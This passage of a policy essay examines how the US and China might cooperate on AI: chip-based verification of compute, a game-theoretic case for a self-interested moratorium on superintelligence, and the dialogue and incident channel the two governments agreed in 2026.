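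Aarne and Petrie acknowledge other limits. Engineers can't check physical defences as rigorously as software, and existing commercial security chips are often not secure enough for the purpose. A state could also secretly make chips without the processor or stockpile old ones, so an international body would have to keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centres, and spies would have to look for anything missing from it. Accounting for these chips may be the hardest part, because China has its own chipmakers. The powers would still have to agree on which sign to watch. A chip could probably record how much computing a training run used more easily than whether a person or an AI had the idea for it.

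Hardware devices could make the doubter's promise last longer. A state that accepted them while they seemed harmless and later changed its mind would have to tamper with its chips or replace them, which would take time and might alert its rival. But a doubter would see little point in the inspections, so the believer might have to pay for those too.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

The most ambitious agreement would be a joint halt to work on superintelligence. Critics say that no state would keep to one, because each would gain by racing while the other paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that pausing can serve a state's own interests if the state is worried enough about losing control of the AI, and offers evidence that this fear is growing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, makes the same case for a wider audience.

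The answer to the critics is sound, but the evidence about fear is thin, consisting mostly of open letters, surveys and government actions from 2023 and 2024. Trump revoked one of those actions, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. The paper has almost nothing on what Chinese leaders fear, although Beijing's 2025 safety framework would have helped its case. Even according to the paper, the major powers still seem to see more to gain than to fear from racing, and problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause.

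The paper also leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its formulas still show how each state should respond if the two disagree about how large the winner's advantage would be. Suppose the states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about the technology. A state that expects the winner to take everything should join a pause only if it rates the harm from losing control at more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. That threshold falls as the winner's advantage shrinks. If a state expects the advantage to be less than about 39 per cent of what it would be if the winner took everything, it should join even if it thinks losing control would be no worse than total defeat.

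A doubter would therefore sign a moratorium readily, but a believer would first have to become afraid of its own AI. The doubter might still abandon the moratorium if the believer cheated. A state that expected the winner's advantage to be 30 per cent of what it would be in a winner-takes-all race would keep pausing while its rival raced only if it considered losing control of AI about twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. Campaigners for a moratorium would probably do better to increase the believer's fear of its own AI and improve ways to detect cheating than to convince the doubter that superintelligence is near.

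### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Trump spoke then of "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump says he discussed standard AI safety guardrails with Xi* found the talk broad and generic.

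Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, set up the dialogue in September and held its first session, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks, so they would be well placed to exchange tariff cuts for restraint on AI. The September summit produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but nothing suggests that either side offered these cuts in return for a promise about AI.

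*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the results, which use nearly the same words. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

The two governments used different terms for AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and its spokesman kept referring to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference is weak evidence of what either side forecasts, because Washington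 now uses the new term for ordinary software too. But it could matter a great deal in a treaty, where a ban on "superintelligence" might cover today's chatbots under Washington's usage and no existing system under Beijing's.

On 10 November Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. The governments had not publicly defined a sign to watch for, even for a warning system.

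Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change from September, when he had wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

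China's account, from the state news agency Xinhua, was much shorter. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports in a single sentence that Xi urged both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The sentence does not mention guardrails. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions that Bessent described.

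Trump may also find it hard to keep his spoken promises. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that this left Trump less able to keep them. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions that Beijing most wants lifted.

By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and, according to Bessent, human control of military decisions. These would all be useful whether AI takes off quickly or spreads slowly, which may be why governments with different expectations could accept them. The two governments had not announced any limit on AI development, a sign that would trigger such a limit, or a way to inspect each other's chips. The second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but reports of the Shenzhen summit do not mention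 it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
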